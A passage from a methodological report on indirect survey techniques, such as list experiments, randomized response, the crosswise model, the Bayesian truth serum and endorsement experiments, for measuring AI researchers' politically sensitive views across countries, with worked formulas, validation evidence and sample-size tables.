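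These gaps equal sensitivity bias only if the lists work properly. Undercounting would make the gap for support too large and the gap for criticism too small, and this allows a rough correction. Let *S* be the size of the sensitivity bias and *U* the amount by which undercounting lowers a list estimate, and suppose that both are the same for support and criticism. Direct minus list is then

*S* + *U* = 14 for support, and *U* − *S* = −8 for criticism

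so *S* is 11 points and *U* is 3, each with a standard error of about 2.5. By this estimate, people in authoritarian countries do hide their views, but a little less than the figure of 14 suggests. The assumption that *U* is the same may well be wrong, because the Russian placebos suggest that popular items lose more points than unpopular ones.

Questions about prejudice gave quite different results. Direct questions showed 4 points more racial prejudice than lists did (nine studies), although researchers had expected them to show less. They showed 1 point less religious prejudice (12 studies) and 1 point less prejudice about sexual orientation (16 studies). None of these differences is statistically significant, and even if lists undercount prejudice by 3 points, the bias in direct questions would still be within about 5 points of zero. People therefore seem to hide their opinions from the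 state much more than they hide unpopular opinions from an interviewer.

Many of these experiments were too small for their purpose. Blair and colleagues estimate that a direct question would probably have been more accurate in 98 of the 264. Only 59 were large enough both to improve on a direct question and to detect the bias reliably. A study with 1,000 respondents can reliably detect only a bias of more than 16 points.

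### What carries over to AI researchers

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published list experiment on AI researchers' views of AI risk. The closest is *Handle with care*, by Jerke, Johann and colleagues, which used one in a survey about scientific misconduct, a topic on which scientists would worry more about their employers and colleagues than about the state. The subtitle of *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) refers to measuring "sensitive AI beliefs", but its respondents are language models. Baobao Zhang's 2019 survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), used direct questions.

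A team therefore has to extrapolate from the general public's answers about their rulers. This is safest for questions about trust in the government's handling of AI, where a reasonable first guess is that Chinese researchers over-report trust by about 11 points, though 5 or 25 would not be surprising. Questions about extinction are less like questions about regime support. Where the main pressure comes from colleagues, the small biases found on questions about prejudice may be a better guide, although colleagues, unlike interviewers, also decide on researchers' jobs and grants.

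The evidence on who hides their views is mixed. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger people, and Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes exaggerated their trust while those with low incomes did not. Most AI researchers in China are young, urban and well paid, so they may misreport more than the average citizen. But Carter and colleagues found that college graduates showed more support for the regime in a list experiment than people who had left school early, so some of the support researchers express could be sincere.

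Nicholson and Huang's term-limit result suggests that a question about a recent, specific decision can be more sensitive than one about trust in general. A question to Chinese researchers about a slowdown could be similarly sensitive soon after officials have denounced the American version. When asked directly about the term limit, 29% of Nicholson and Huang's respondents chose the neutral answer. Nicholson and Huang treat most of them as silent opponents, but the list estimate of support among them was 44%, with an interval of 19–70%, so they could equally have been supporters. A team should not assume that people who choose "no opinion" on a slowdown secretly support one.

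The Russian surveys also show that a list without a placebo can be seriously misleading. The placebo could be a technical opinion, such as support for a programming language, because it carries no risk and researchers can also ask about it directly. But with 300 respondents per country, the difference between the sensitive gap and the placebo gap would have a standard error of about 16 points, so researchers could reliably detect only a bias of about 43 points or more.

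Using opposite wordings is more efficient. The same 300 people answer one list that includes "I trust my government to regulate AI" and another, with different control statements, that includes "I do not trust my government to regulate AI". Undercounting lowers both estimates, while fear moves them in opposite directions, so the calculation used for the pooled studies can separate the two effects. The standard error of the bias falls to about 8 points, and the smallest detectable bias to about 22, which is still twice the likely bias. Anyone who answers "zero" to the first list also reveals that they do not trust the government, so a team should not use that wording where this could harm respondents.

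## Randomized response and the crosswise model

Randomized response hides each answer behind a chance event, such as the roll of a die, instead of among control statements. The team never sees the roll but knows its odds, so it can subtract the effect of chance from the group's total. This method loses far less precision than a list experiment. But respondents have to follow unusual instructions, and the validation studies show that many don't.

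### Three designs

Warner, in *Randomized Response*, proposed the method in 1965. Each respondent gets a spinner that points to one of two opposite statements. In a survey of AI researchers these could be "I doubt that my government can regulate AI well" and "I do not doubt that my government can regulate AI well". The respondent spins it out of sight and says only "true" or "false". Let *p* be the chance that the spinner picks the first statement and *λ* the share of respondents who answer "true". People who hold the doubt answer "true" when the spinner picks the first statement, and everyone else does so when it picks the second, so

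*λ* = *T* × *p* + (1 − *T*) × (1 − *p*)

where *T* is the true prevalence. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = (*λ* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

If the spinner picks the first statement three times in four (*p* = 0.75) and 42.5% of respondents answer "true", the estimate is (0.425 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 35%. If *p* were one half, both kinds of respondent would answer "true" equally often and the answers couldn't be used to estimate anything, while a *p* of 1 would make it a direct question.

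Forced response is easier to explain, because there is only one question. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* reprints the instructions from a survey in Nigeria that asked people whether they had known any militants. Respondents rolled a die while the interviewer looked away. They had to say "no" if it showed 1, "yes" if it showed 6, and the truth if it showed 2, 3, 4 or 5. The same die would work for "Do you worry about your government's use of AI to monitor people?" One sixth of respondents say "yes" because of the die, and four sixths answer for themselves, so

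*λ* = 1/6 + (4/6) × *T*, and therefore *T* = (*λ* − 1/6) / (4/6)

If 120 of 300 researchers (40%) say "yes", the estimate is (0.400 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 35%.

The crosswise model, which Jun-Wu Yu and colleagues introduced in 2008, needs no die. Respondents read a sensitive statement and a harmless one whose prevalence is known:

- AI companies in my country are careless about safety.
- My mother was born in January, February or March.

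They then report whether their two answers are the same (both true or both false) or different. About a quarter of mothers were born in those months, so *p* is 0.25. The formula is Warner's, with the mother's birthday replacing the spinner and *λ* now the share who answer "same". If 57.5% answer "same", the estimate is (0.575 + 0.25 − 1) / (−0.5) = 35%.

### How much precision each design costs

The standard error of *λ* is calculated as for any percentage. To get from *λ* to *T*, the team subtracts a constant, which adds no error, and then divides by a number smaller than one, which increases the error. In the die example, the standard error of *λ* is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 300), or 2.8 percentage points, and dividing by 4/6 raises it to 4.2. The crosswise model divides by 0.5, which doubles a standard error of 2.9 points to 5.7. The table compares both designs with a direct question and a standard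 list experiment, assuming that everyone follows the instructions. The last column shows how biased direct answers must be for each design to give a more accurate estimate for a single country.

| 300 respondents per country, true prevalence 35% | Standard error | Respondents needed to match 300 direct answers | Detectable gap between two countries | Bias at which it beats a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
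| Direct question | 2.8 points | 300 | 11 points | – |
| Forced response (die) | 4.2 | about 710 | 17 | 3 points |
| Crosswise model (*p* = 0.25) | 5.7 | about 1,290 | 23 | 5 |
| Standard list | 10.5 | about 4,400 | 42 | 10 |

On paper, both designs are much more precise than a list experiment. Forced response looks more precise than the crosswise model only because this die gives respondents less protection. A crosswise question whose harmless statement is true of one person in six would also have a standard error of 4.2 points. A forced-response device that dictates "yes" a quarter of the time and "no" a quarter of the time would have a standard error of 5.7 points.

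### What an answer gives away

A forced-response answer still gives some information about the person's view. Worried researchers say "yes" five times in six, and unworried ones once in six. If 35% of the group are worried, someone who says "yes" has a 73% chance of being worried, and someone who says "no" has a 10% chance. In the crosswise example, answering "different" raises the chance that someone is worried from 35% to 62%, and answering "same" lowers it to 15%.

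Computer scientists call this kind of protection local differential privacy. *Randomized response, differential privacy, and the elusive biased coin* (2015), a blog post, recommends randomized response as an easy way to explain the idea and describes the setting as a survey by an "untrusted statistician". "Local" means that respondents add the noise themselves, before anyone else sees the answer. The exact guarantee is a limit on a ratio. A method is *ε*-locally differentially private if, for every possible reply and any two true answers,

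probability of the reply given one true answer ≤ e^*ε* × probability of the reply given the other

For the die, the largest ratio is (5/6) / (1/6) = 5, so *ε* is ln 5, or about 1.6. For the crosswise question, it is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so *ε* is about 1.1. One reply can therefore multiply someone's prior odds that a respondent holds the sensitive view by at most 5 or 3, respectively. This limit would hold even if a court seized the data or a team member sold it, provided that nobody else saw the die or knows the birthday, whereas a promise of confidentiality depends on the people who make it. A list experiment has no finite *ε*, because the highest possible count shows for certain that the respondent agreed with the sensitive item.

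The limits multiply when a survey asks several related questions. Suppose a survey asks three questions about a government's handling of AI, and the truthful answer to all three is "yes" for researchers who distrust that handling and "no" for everyone else. If someone says "yes" three times, with a fresh roll each time, the odds that this person distrusts the government rise by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and the probability rises above 98%. A team should therefore use the method for only one or two questions.

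### Evidence from people whose true answers were known

*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) pooled 38 studies published up to 2000. Six of them questioned people known from records to have the sensitive trait, such as a conviction or a failed course, so every denial was false. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomized response and 49% with other methods. Face-to-face interviews had only slightly more wrong answers (42%) than randomized response, and did better than it in two of the six studies. Because everyone questioned had the trait, these studies could not detect false admissions.

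The other 32 studies had no records to check answers against, so Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues counted a higher estimate of an embarrassing trait as a better one. By that standard, randomized response usually did better, and its advantage was larger for more sensitive topics. However, mistakes can also raise an estimate. Of the 38 studies, 26 were American and none came from China.

The best result for the method comes from Mississippi, where voters in 2011 rejected a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro phoned 2,655 people who had voted in 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong. In the official results, 65% of voters there had voted "no", but only 30% of respondents said so when asked directly. Excluding those who gave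 no clear answer, the figure was 40%.

The survey also asked 943 randomly chosen respondents a randomized version of the question. They tossed a coin and said "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted "yes". Only people who had voted "no" and tossed tails should have said "no", so doubling the share of "no" answers estimates the "no" vote. About 31.5% of those who answered said "no", giving an estimate of 63%, two points from the actual result. A list experiment in the same survey gave 44%. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' weighted county estimates, the average error was 24 points for the direct question, 15 for the list and 4 for randomized response. Fewer people declined to answer the randomized question (13%) than the direct one (19%), though only 2% declined the list.

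The Mississippi result is less reassuring because the sensitive answer was "no". People who don't understand or trust the procedure often say "no" whatever the coin shows, and here that habit would have pushed the estimate towards the truth. Rosenfeld and colleagues first let respondents practise on a question about whether they had voted. All of them had, so the right answer was "yes" after either toss, but about 8% said "no". If 8% also said "no" regardless on the main question, the estimate from everyone else would fall from 63% to about 51%. The team argues against this explanation because counties with more wrong answers in the practice round did not have higher estimates. The coin tosses also look doubtful, since 65% of those who reported how the first one landed said heads.

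Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) studied voter turnout and questioned whether randomized response had ever worked properly. Rosenfeld and colleagues think that study's telephone survey went wrong partly because it had no practice round, which a team can easily add.

### Why people refuse to say "yes"

Forced response requires some people to admit to something that isn't true. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, ran nine experiments and found that respondents worried that others would take an innocent reply for a confession. As a result, randomized response often gave lower estimates than direct questions, and some of its estimates were below zero. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the question merely presented it that way.

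The estimate can be negative if some people who roll a 6 say "no" instead of the required "yes". If 5% of a group hold a view, 20% should answer "yes", made up of 16.7% who rolled a 6 and 3.3% who answered truthfully. If three in ten of those who rolled a 6 say "no", only 15% of the group answer "yes", and the formula gives (0.150 − 0.167) / 0.667 = −2.5%.

In a comparison between countries, the error may look like a real difference. A professor in Wuhan who is not worried about state surveillance and rolls a 6 has to tell a foreign survey team that she is. A professor in Utrecht can say the same about the Dutch government without hesitation. If 35% of researchers in both countries are worried, everyone in the Netherlands follows the die, and half of those in China who roll a 6 answer "no" instead, the estimates will be 35% for the Netherlands and 22.5% for China. Refusal would be most common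 where the question is most sensitive, so forced response is a poor choice for questions about the Chinese state.

### False admissions in the crosswise model

The crosswise model avoids that problem, because nobody has to say "yes" to anything. It also gives higher estimates of embarrassing behaviour than direct questions do, and for years researchers took this as proof that it worked.

Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested the crosswise model with questions to which almost nobody could truthfully say yes. They asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ and whether they had ever had Chagas disease, a tropical infection that is very rare in Germany. Asked directly, none of 548 people reported a transplant and two of 547 reported the disease. The crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%.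 The same survey's crosswise estimate of excessive drinking was 12 percentage points above the direct one, and much of that gap could also be false positives.

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, checked answers person by person. About 6,200 Americans recruited online played one of two dice games for a $2 bonus and were later asked whether they had reported the result honestly. In one game, players privately predicted a roll and then said whether they had been right. One in six should have been right by chance, so the team estimated from the excess of winners that about 25% had cheated. Only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly, and forced response did no better. With the crosswise model, almost 30% admitted it, but so did 11% of the people who had not cheated.

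Those two rates produce an overall estimate of about 15%, closer to the true 25% than any other method's. But more than half of that 15% are honest players counted as cheaters. A check against the overall total would have made the crosswise model look most accurate, although it classified individuals no more accurately than the direct question. The same caution applies to Mississippi, where the official results could confirm the total but not the individual answers. In the other game, where the website could see the roll, only 5% cheated. There the direct question gave roughly the right figure, and the crosswise estimate was about 8 points too high.

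Careless answers can explain much of this, because they pull crosswise estimates towards 50%, as they do list estimates. People who pick at random choose "same" half the time, which the formula converts to a prevalence of 50%. If 20% answer at random, a true prevalence of 5% appears as 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. By the same arithmetic, Höglinger and Diekmann's 8% of false transplants would need 16% of respondents to answer at random. They found more than one cause, though. Excluding some of the harmless questions reduced the false admissions for one item, perhaps because the assumed share of "yes" answers was wrong, and people who sped through the instructions also contributed. Walzenbach and Hinz (2019), in *Pouring water into wine*, estimated that 30% of their own respondents were inattentive.

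Defenders of the crosswise model argue, as in *More than random responding*, that careless answers don't fully explain its results. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, told some of 1,946 students to make themselves look good when answering a question about a traffic offence. This badly distorted the direct answers but left the crosswise estimate unchanged, and students rated the crosswise question as more confidential. These results are encouraging, but the instruction wouldn't have changed random answers either, so the experiment can't show whether the crosswise format made students feel protected or confused them.

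### Correcting for careless answers

Atsusaka and Stevenson (2021), in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*, estimate the share of inattentive respondents by adding a second crosswise question, the anchor, whose sensitive statement is true of nobody. For AI researchers, that statement could be "I have criticised my government's AI policy in a speech to the UN Security Council", paired with a new harmless statement that is true of a quarter of people.

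1. If everyone paid attention, 75% would answer "same" to the anchor, because both statements are false for them. If everyone guessed, 50% would.
2. Suppose that 70% answer "same". The attentive share is (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 80%.
3. The careless 20% have therefore added 0.2 × 50% = 10 points to the estimate from the main question. If that estimate was 14%, the attentive people account for 4 points of it.
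4. Dividing by their share gives 4% / 0.8 = 5%, the true figure.

The correction assumes that careless people choose "same" half the time, which the team can ensure by randomising the order of the two options. It also assumes that people pay equal attention to both questions and that neither question affects answers to the other. Atsusaka and Stevenson advise making the two questions look alike, keeping them on the same topic and randomising their order. In their simulations, the corrected estimate stayed accurate even when people with the sensitive trait were more careless than others. They also re-examined 49 published crosswise estimates, many of which would no longer differ significantly from the direct answers if 20% or more of respondents had been inattentive.

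Correcting the estimate also makes it less precise, because the team has to estimate the careless share from the same respondents. With 300 people, 80% of them attentive, the standard error is about 9 points at a true prevalence of 5%, which makes the result useless. At a true prevalence of 35%, it is about 7.4 points. Without the correction, the estimate would be 38% with a standard error of 5.7 points, for a typical total error of 6.5 points. The correction therefore slightly increases the error when the view is common and the sample is small. The anchor is still worth including to check whether careless answering differs between countries. But with 300 people in each country, it would reliably detect only differences of more than about 40 percentage points in the careless share, so a team should pool several anchors or ask everyone to practise first.

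### Researchers who can do the arithmetic

Most validation studies questioned the general public, students or paid online respondents. AI researchers will understand the instructions more easily, and many already know the theory, since Google built a form of randomized response into its Chrome browser in 2014. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model* found fewer false admissions among highly educated people when they got detailed instructions and comprehension questions. AI researchers should therefore be less confused by the method, though busy professors may answer as carelessly as anyone else.

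The same skill lets researchers work out which answer is safer, which other respondents may never notice. With *p* at 0.25, anyone who applies the formula can see that answering "different" raises the chance that a respondent holds the sensitive view from 35% to 62%, while answering "same" lowers it to 15%. "Same" is therefore the safer answer, although advocates of the crosswise model say that neither answer is safe. A nervous researcher who holds the view can answer "same" for protection. If a fifth of those who should have said "different" did this, the share of "same" answers would rise from 57.5% to 66% and the estimate would fall from 35% to 18%. The anchor can expose some of this, because people with nothing to hide who avoid "different" push its estimate below zero. Choosing a *p* closer to one half makes the safer answer less attractive but adds error. With *p* at 0.35, the standard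 error is 9.6 points, almost as large as a list experiment's.

AI researchers also know that a website can record everything that happens on it. Höglinger and Jann stored the rolls of their on-screen die without telling the players, and used them to identify the cheats in one of the games. A researcher in Beijing has no reason to believe that a foreign university's on-screen die is any different. A real coin or die solves this, but respondents have to get up and find one. Höglinger and Jann's forced-response question had a neater solution. Respondents chose one of twelve numbered fields in their heads, without clicking on it, and then clicked a button that revealed an instruction in every field. The site could record all twelve instructions but not which one applied.

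Birthdays are a weak choice in China because an official who identified a respondent could probably look up the mother's birthday and work out the sensitive answer. Chinese identity numbers contain the holder's date of birth, and the police keep household registers. The limit of 3 on the odds would then no longer apply. Many older people in China also count birthdays by the lunar calendar, which could change the share born in "January, February or March". If the true share were 30% instead of 25%, a prevalence of 35% would be estimated as 38%. It is better to ask about something that is not in any register, such as the first digit of the house number of an acquaintance whom the respondent picks privately. Höglinger and Jann used such digits in another part of their survey, where 78.4% of the numbers began with 1 to 5, close to the predicted 77.8%. Chinese addresses may follow a different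 pattern, so the team should check by asking a separate group only for the digit.

With 300 respondents per country, the crosswise model therefore suits questions about widely held views that people in one country have strong reasons to hide. It estimates the gap between two countries better than a direct question does once the bias in direct answers differs between them by more than about 7 points. If Chinese researchers over-report trust in the government's handling of AI by about 11 points and Europeans hardly do, the crosswise model should give the better estimate. For extinction estimates, where the bias is probably smaller, a direct question is still better.

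## Paying for honesty, asking about colleagues, and endorsement experiments

List experiments and the crosswise model make honesty safer by hiding each person's answer. A team can also pay people for honesty, ask them about their colleagues' views instead of their own, or mention a government or company in passing and see whether the answers change.

### How the Bayesian truth serum scores an answer

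Nobody can check whether a researcher really doubts the government, so a team cannot simply pay for true answers. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a way round this called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what percentage of respondents will give each answer. The score is

score = ln( *x* / *y* ) + *α* × Σ *x*ₖ × ln( *p*ₖ / *x*ₖ )

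In the first part, *x* is the share of people who gave the same answer as the respondent, and *y* is the geometric mean of people's predictions of that share (the *n*th root of the product of *n* predictions). This part is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. The second part scores the respondent's own predictions, *p*ₖ, against the actual share *x*ₖ for each possible answer *k*. It is zero if the predictions are perfect and negative otherwise. The team can choose any positive weight *α*.

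Suppose the question is whether the government can regulate AI well. Researchers start out thinking it equally likely that 60% or 20% of their profession doubts it. Doubters treat their own doubt as evidence and now think 60% three times as likely as 20%, so they predict that 50% will express doubt. Researchers without doubts think 20% twice as likely as 60%, so they predict 33%. If everyone answers honestly, the first part of the score is as follows.

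| | If 60% doubt | If 20% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction of the share who doubt | 42.5% | 36.1% |
| Score for "I doubt it" | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| Score for "I don't doubt it" | −0.34 | +0.24 |

A doubter who answers honestly can expect 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59 = +0.11 points, while one who lies can expect −0.19. People without doubts can expect +0.05 for honesty and −0.28 for lying. Honest answers score higher because people who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do, so they expect others to underestimate it.

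The proof assumes that the sample is large enough that one answer barely moves the averages. Respondents must start with the same beliefs about how opinion might be divided, and people with the same view must draw the same conclusion from holding it. They must also care only about their expected score and believe that everyone else is answering honestly. Later versions relax some of these conditions, usually with more complicated rules. Lehmann (2024), who reviewed the mechanisms proposed since Prelec's, suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

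### The survey of American psychologists

The closest precedent among surveys of scientists is one that Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec published in 2012. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities and asked whether they had ever engaged in ten questionable research practices, such as reporting only the studies that "worked". About 36% (2,155) responded, but a third of them quit before the end.

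The survey was anonymous, so the team couldn't pay respondents according to their scores. Instead, it promised to donate to a charity each respondent chose from a list of five. The team told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by Prelec's formula, and linked to his article instead of explaining the formula. It told the control group only that it would make a donation.

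| Has done this at least once | Control group | Truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Reported only studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Failed to report all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Claimed to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopped collecting data early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsified data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Across the nine practices other than falsifying data, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%. Only the differences for stopping early and for claiming a prediction were still significant after correcting for ten tests. The effect tended to be larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend, which is consistent with the serum reducing lying. That pattern was much weaker without the item on falsified data, which few people admitted in either group.

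The experiment cannot show that the formula itself had any effect. The serum group was both asked to be honest and rewarded for it, and few respondents are likely to have worked out how the score was calculated. A plain statement that the team would check the answers might have worked equally well. The team also assumed that higher figures were more accurate, and it had no records to check them against.

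Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, objected that some of the questions covered practices an honest researcher could hardly deny, such as deciding whether to collect more data after seeing the results. They also objected that the share of people who have ever done something doesn't show how often they do it. In their own survey of 1,138 German psychologists, 47% admitted that they had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected finding. After allowing for how often respondents said they did this, Fiedler and Schwarz estimated that the practice affected about 10% of findings.

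*Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* replies that the German admission rates were only slightly lower than the American ones and basically confirm them, since the earlier publicity had probably made respondents wary. The objection about frequency matters little for opinions, because people either hold an opinion at the time of the survey or don't, but the objection about ambiguity applies fully to words like "worry" and "safety".

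Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues (2017), in *Questionable research practices among italian research psychologists*, repeated the survey in Italy with 277 respondents. They left out the truth serum because it had made little difference and cost extra.

### When the feared cost is political

Blair and colleagues set out four conditions for sensitivity bias, and the truth serum can offset only the last, the harm respondents expect from answering honestly.

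In the example above, honesty is worth 0.30 points more to a doubter than lying, or $15 if the team pays $50 per point. A researcher who values a job at $200,000 would then find honesty worthwhile only if the chance of losing the job over the answer seemed smaller than about 1 in 13,000. Few people do this calculation, but it shows that even a remote danger can outweigh the reward. The psychologists mostly risked embarrassment, and their survey was anonymous.

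Widespread fear could also reward lying, because respondents who expect others to hide their doubts could earn more by hiding their own. Suppose people predict that 20% of respondents will admit to doubts but only 10% do. Those who admit to doubts score ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.69, and those who deny them score ln(0.90/0.80) = +0.12.

Paying respondents by score is also difficult because it requires linking each payment to a person's answers, and the team has promised not to keep such links. Donating the money instead avoids that problem, but a foreign team offering money for "truthful" opinions about the Chinese government might frighten the people it wants to reassure. The truth serum is better suited to milder pressure, such as a wish to agree with colleagues. A team that uses it should give it to a random half of respondents in every country to see whether answers change.

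### Asking what colleagues think

Instead of asking researchers whether they worry about government surveillance, a team can ask, "What percentage of AI researchers at institutions like yours worry about government surveillance?" The pilot questions about what referents want to hear also ask about other people, but they are meant to find sensitive topics, while this question is meant to estimate researchers' opinions. Respondents can report a worry without saying it is their own, but this gives them little protection, because an official may assume that people who say most colleagues are worried are worried themselves. In China, claiming that a whole department distrusts the government could even sound worse than expressing a private doubt.

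The answers mix the respondent's own view, real knowledge of colleagues, and guesses based on the news. The truth serum depends on this mixture, but the mixture makes the average guess a poor measure of opinion. In the example above, doubters guess 50% and others guess 33%. If 60% of researchers in country A and 20% in country B doubt the government, the average guesses will be 43% and 37%, so a real gap of 40 points will appear as a gap of less than 7.

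Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research*, pooled surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. *Negativland*, a commentary on publication bias in psychology, reports a figure of 14% for falsification when surveys asked about colleagues instead. The gap doesn't prove that scientists lied about their own conduct, because many people can know about the same cheat. If 2% of scientists cheat and each respondent would have heard about misconduct by any of seven or eight colleagues, about 14% will know of a case even if everyone answers honestly.

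Asking for percentages doesn't solve the problem. In the Italian survey, 2.3% of psychologists admitted falsifying data, but the average guess was that 18.7% of their peers had. The American team had also asked what share of the people who had used each practice would admit it, and divided the admission rate by that share to get a corrected estimate of how common the practice was. Agnoli and colleagues did the same in Italy. Across the ten practices, the average prevalence was 27% based on admissions, 48% based on guesses about others and 82% based on the corrected estimates. Agnoli and colleagues doubt that the questions about other people are valid measures of behaviour.

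The direct and colleague questions ranked the two countries differently. American psychologists admitted slightly more practices on average than Italians (29.9% against 27.3%), but Italians gave higher estimates of how common the practices were among their peers (47.5% against 39.1%). Either Italians hide more or they are more suspicious of one another, and the data cannot show which. The same uncertainty would arise in a survey of Chinese and American AI researchers.

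Fiedler and Schwarz tested how carefully people make such guesses. They asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands to estimate the percentage of all hypothesis tests that involved each practice. That percentage should be far lower than the percentage of scientists who had ever used the practice, but the students' guesses nearly matched the share of American psychologists who had admitted using it at least once. The students were probably judging how familiar or plausible the practices sounded.

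Mirta Galesic and colleagues (2018) asked voters in the United States and France what share of their social contacts would vote for each candidate. The answers predicted the results better than the usual question about the voter's own intention. But most voters hear their friends talk about candidates, whereas people may never learn what their friends think about a subject that is risky to discuss in their country. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed. If Chinese researchers keep quiet about surveillance, they could similarly underestimate how many of their colleagues agree with them.

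Questions about colleagues are still useful for measuring what researchers believe their profession thinks, which influences what they are willing to say. A team should report the answers as perceptions of the profession, not as a corrected estimate of researchers' own opinions.

### How an endorsement experiment works

An endorsement experiment measures how people feel about a politically sensitive government, company or group without asking about it directly. Respondents rate a policy, and a random half are first told who backs it. People tend to like a proposal more if they like its supporters, so the difference between the two halves' ratings indicates how respondents feel about the endorser. Each respondent could have many reasons for a high or low rating, so a single rating doesn't reveal that person's view of the endorser.

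Researchers have used endorsement experiments where direct questions work poorly. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that about 40% of people in Afghanistan and Pakistan refuse to answer direct questions about militant groups. In a survey of 6,000 Pakistanis, described in The Monkey Cage's *Who Support Islamic Militants in Pakistan* (2011), half the respondents learned that militants backed the policies they were rating. Most Pakistanis disliked the militants, and support was strongest among the middle class and people most committed to democratic values. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, used the same method in 204 villages in the heartland of the Taliban insurgency.

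For AI researchers, the team needs a policy that the named body really supports, since an invented endorsement would deceive respondents. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, for example, calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk. Everyone could rate this proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support):

"Governments should set up a system for testing AI according to how risky it is."

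A random half would see one more sentence: "The Chinese government has proposed this." Suppose 300 researchers in each country take part and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.

| Average rating | No endorser | Chinese government named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in China | 3.60 | 3.75 | +0.15 |
| Researchers in the US | 3.60 | 3.20 | −0.40 |

Each difference has a standard error of √(1/150 + 1/150) = 0.12 points. Chance could easily explain the result for China but not the one for the United States. The two results differ by 0.55 points, with a standard error of 0.16, so the endorsement clearly had different effects in the two countries.

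The +0.15 is the endorsement's average effect on support for the policy. It doesn't mean that 15% of researchers in China support their government. The average would be +0.15 if 15% of them raised their rating by one point and nobody else changed theirs, but also if 40% raised their rating by a point and 25% lowered it by a point. In the first case researchers would be largely indifferent to the government, and in the second they would be sharply divided. The size of the effect also depends on the policy, because people with firm views on AI testing have little reason to care who else supports it.

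The same experiment can use companies. In 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI both signed, so a team could attach either name to the same proposal in every country and compare how researchers react to an American and a Chinese company.

EGAP warns that an endorsement can have no effect if respondents already know about it. Many researchers in Beijing will know their government's position, so those shown no endorser may be thinking of it anyway. A small difference in ratings between the groups would then look like indifference to the endorser. Respondents may also skim past the sentence naming the endorser, so the team should ask at the end who had backed the proposal. A company's endorsement can also suggest that a rule is technically workable, which could raise the rating of someone who dislikes the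 company.

In China, the main weakness of endorsement experiments is that the endorsement also reveals the expected answer. Someone in Pakistan who opposed a school reform after hearing that militants liked it was not visibly criticising anybody powerful, but a researcher in Wuhan who gives a low rating to a proposal labelled as the government's comes much closer to open dissent. If the government's endorsement raises ratings there, the increase could reflect approval, fear or both. The method works better for measuring Chinese researchers' feelings about foreign governments and companies, or American employees' feelings about rival firms.

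The Mississippi referendum provides some evidence that endorsement experiments can recover hidden opinion. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that an endorsement experiment and randomized response had the least bias of the methods they tested, sometimes as little as a tenth of the direct question's. However, they needed a statistical model to turn the endorsement ratings into a vote share, and with only one item the endorsement estimates were noisier than those from the other indirect methods.

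Using several policies reduces the noise. Bullock, Imai and Shapiro (2011) developed a model that pools several policies and endorsers, and it had reasonable bias and power in their simulations. Suppose every respondent in the example above rates four proposals, two of them chosen at random to carry the endorsement. Once the team adjusts for differences in the proposals' popularity, the standard error in each country falls from 0.12 to 0.06 or less. Teams can also analyze endorsements together with a list experiment, which adds data but requires more assumptions.

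### What each method yields and how many people it needs

The table shows how many respondents per country a team needs for 80% power, assuming that guesses about colleagues have a standard deviation of 25 points. The figure for real gaps in opinion uses the earlier example, in which the gap in guesses is a sixth the size of the real gap.

| Method | What it yields | Respondents needed per country |
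|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Share who say they hold the view | About 390 to detect a 10-point gap between countries |
| Truth serum for everyone | The same share, perhaps with less bias | About 390 for the same gap |
| Truth serum for a random half | Effect of the serum on answers | About 1,040 to detect a rise from 27% to 35% |
| Question about colleagues | Average belief about what others think | About 100 to detect a 10-point gap in guesses, but about 3,500 to detect a 10-point gap in real opinion |
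| Endorsement, one policy | Change in support for a policy when a body backs it | About 1,000 to detect a difference of a quarter of a scale point between countries |
| Endorsement, four policies | The same | About 250 for the same difference |

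## Testing whether a set of questions measures the same thing in each country

Indirect questions hide individual answers, but they are little help in testing whether researchers in two countries use an answer scale in the same way. A team can test this by asking several direct questions about the same attitude. If one question is out of line with the others in only one country, something about that question probably differs there. Survey researchers call this a test of measurement invariance, which means that the questions relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in every group.

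### How an attitude becomes an answer
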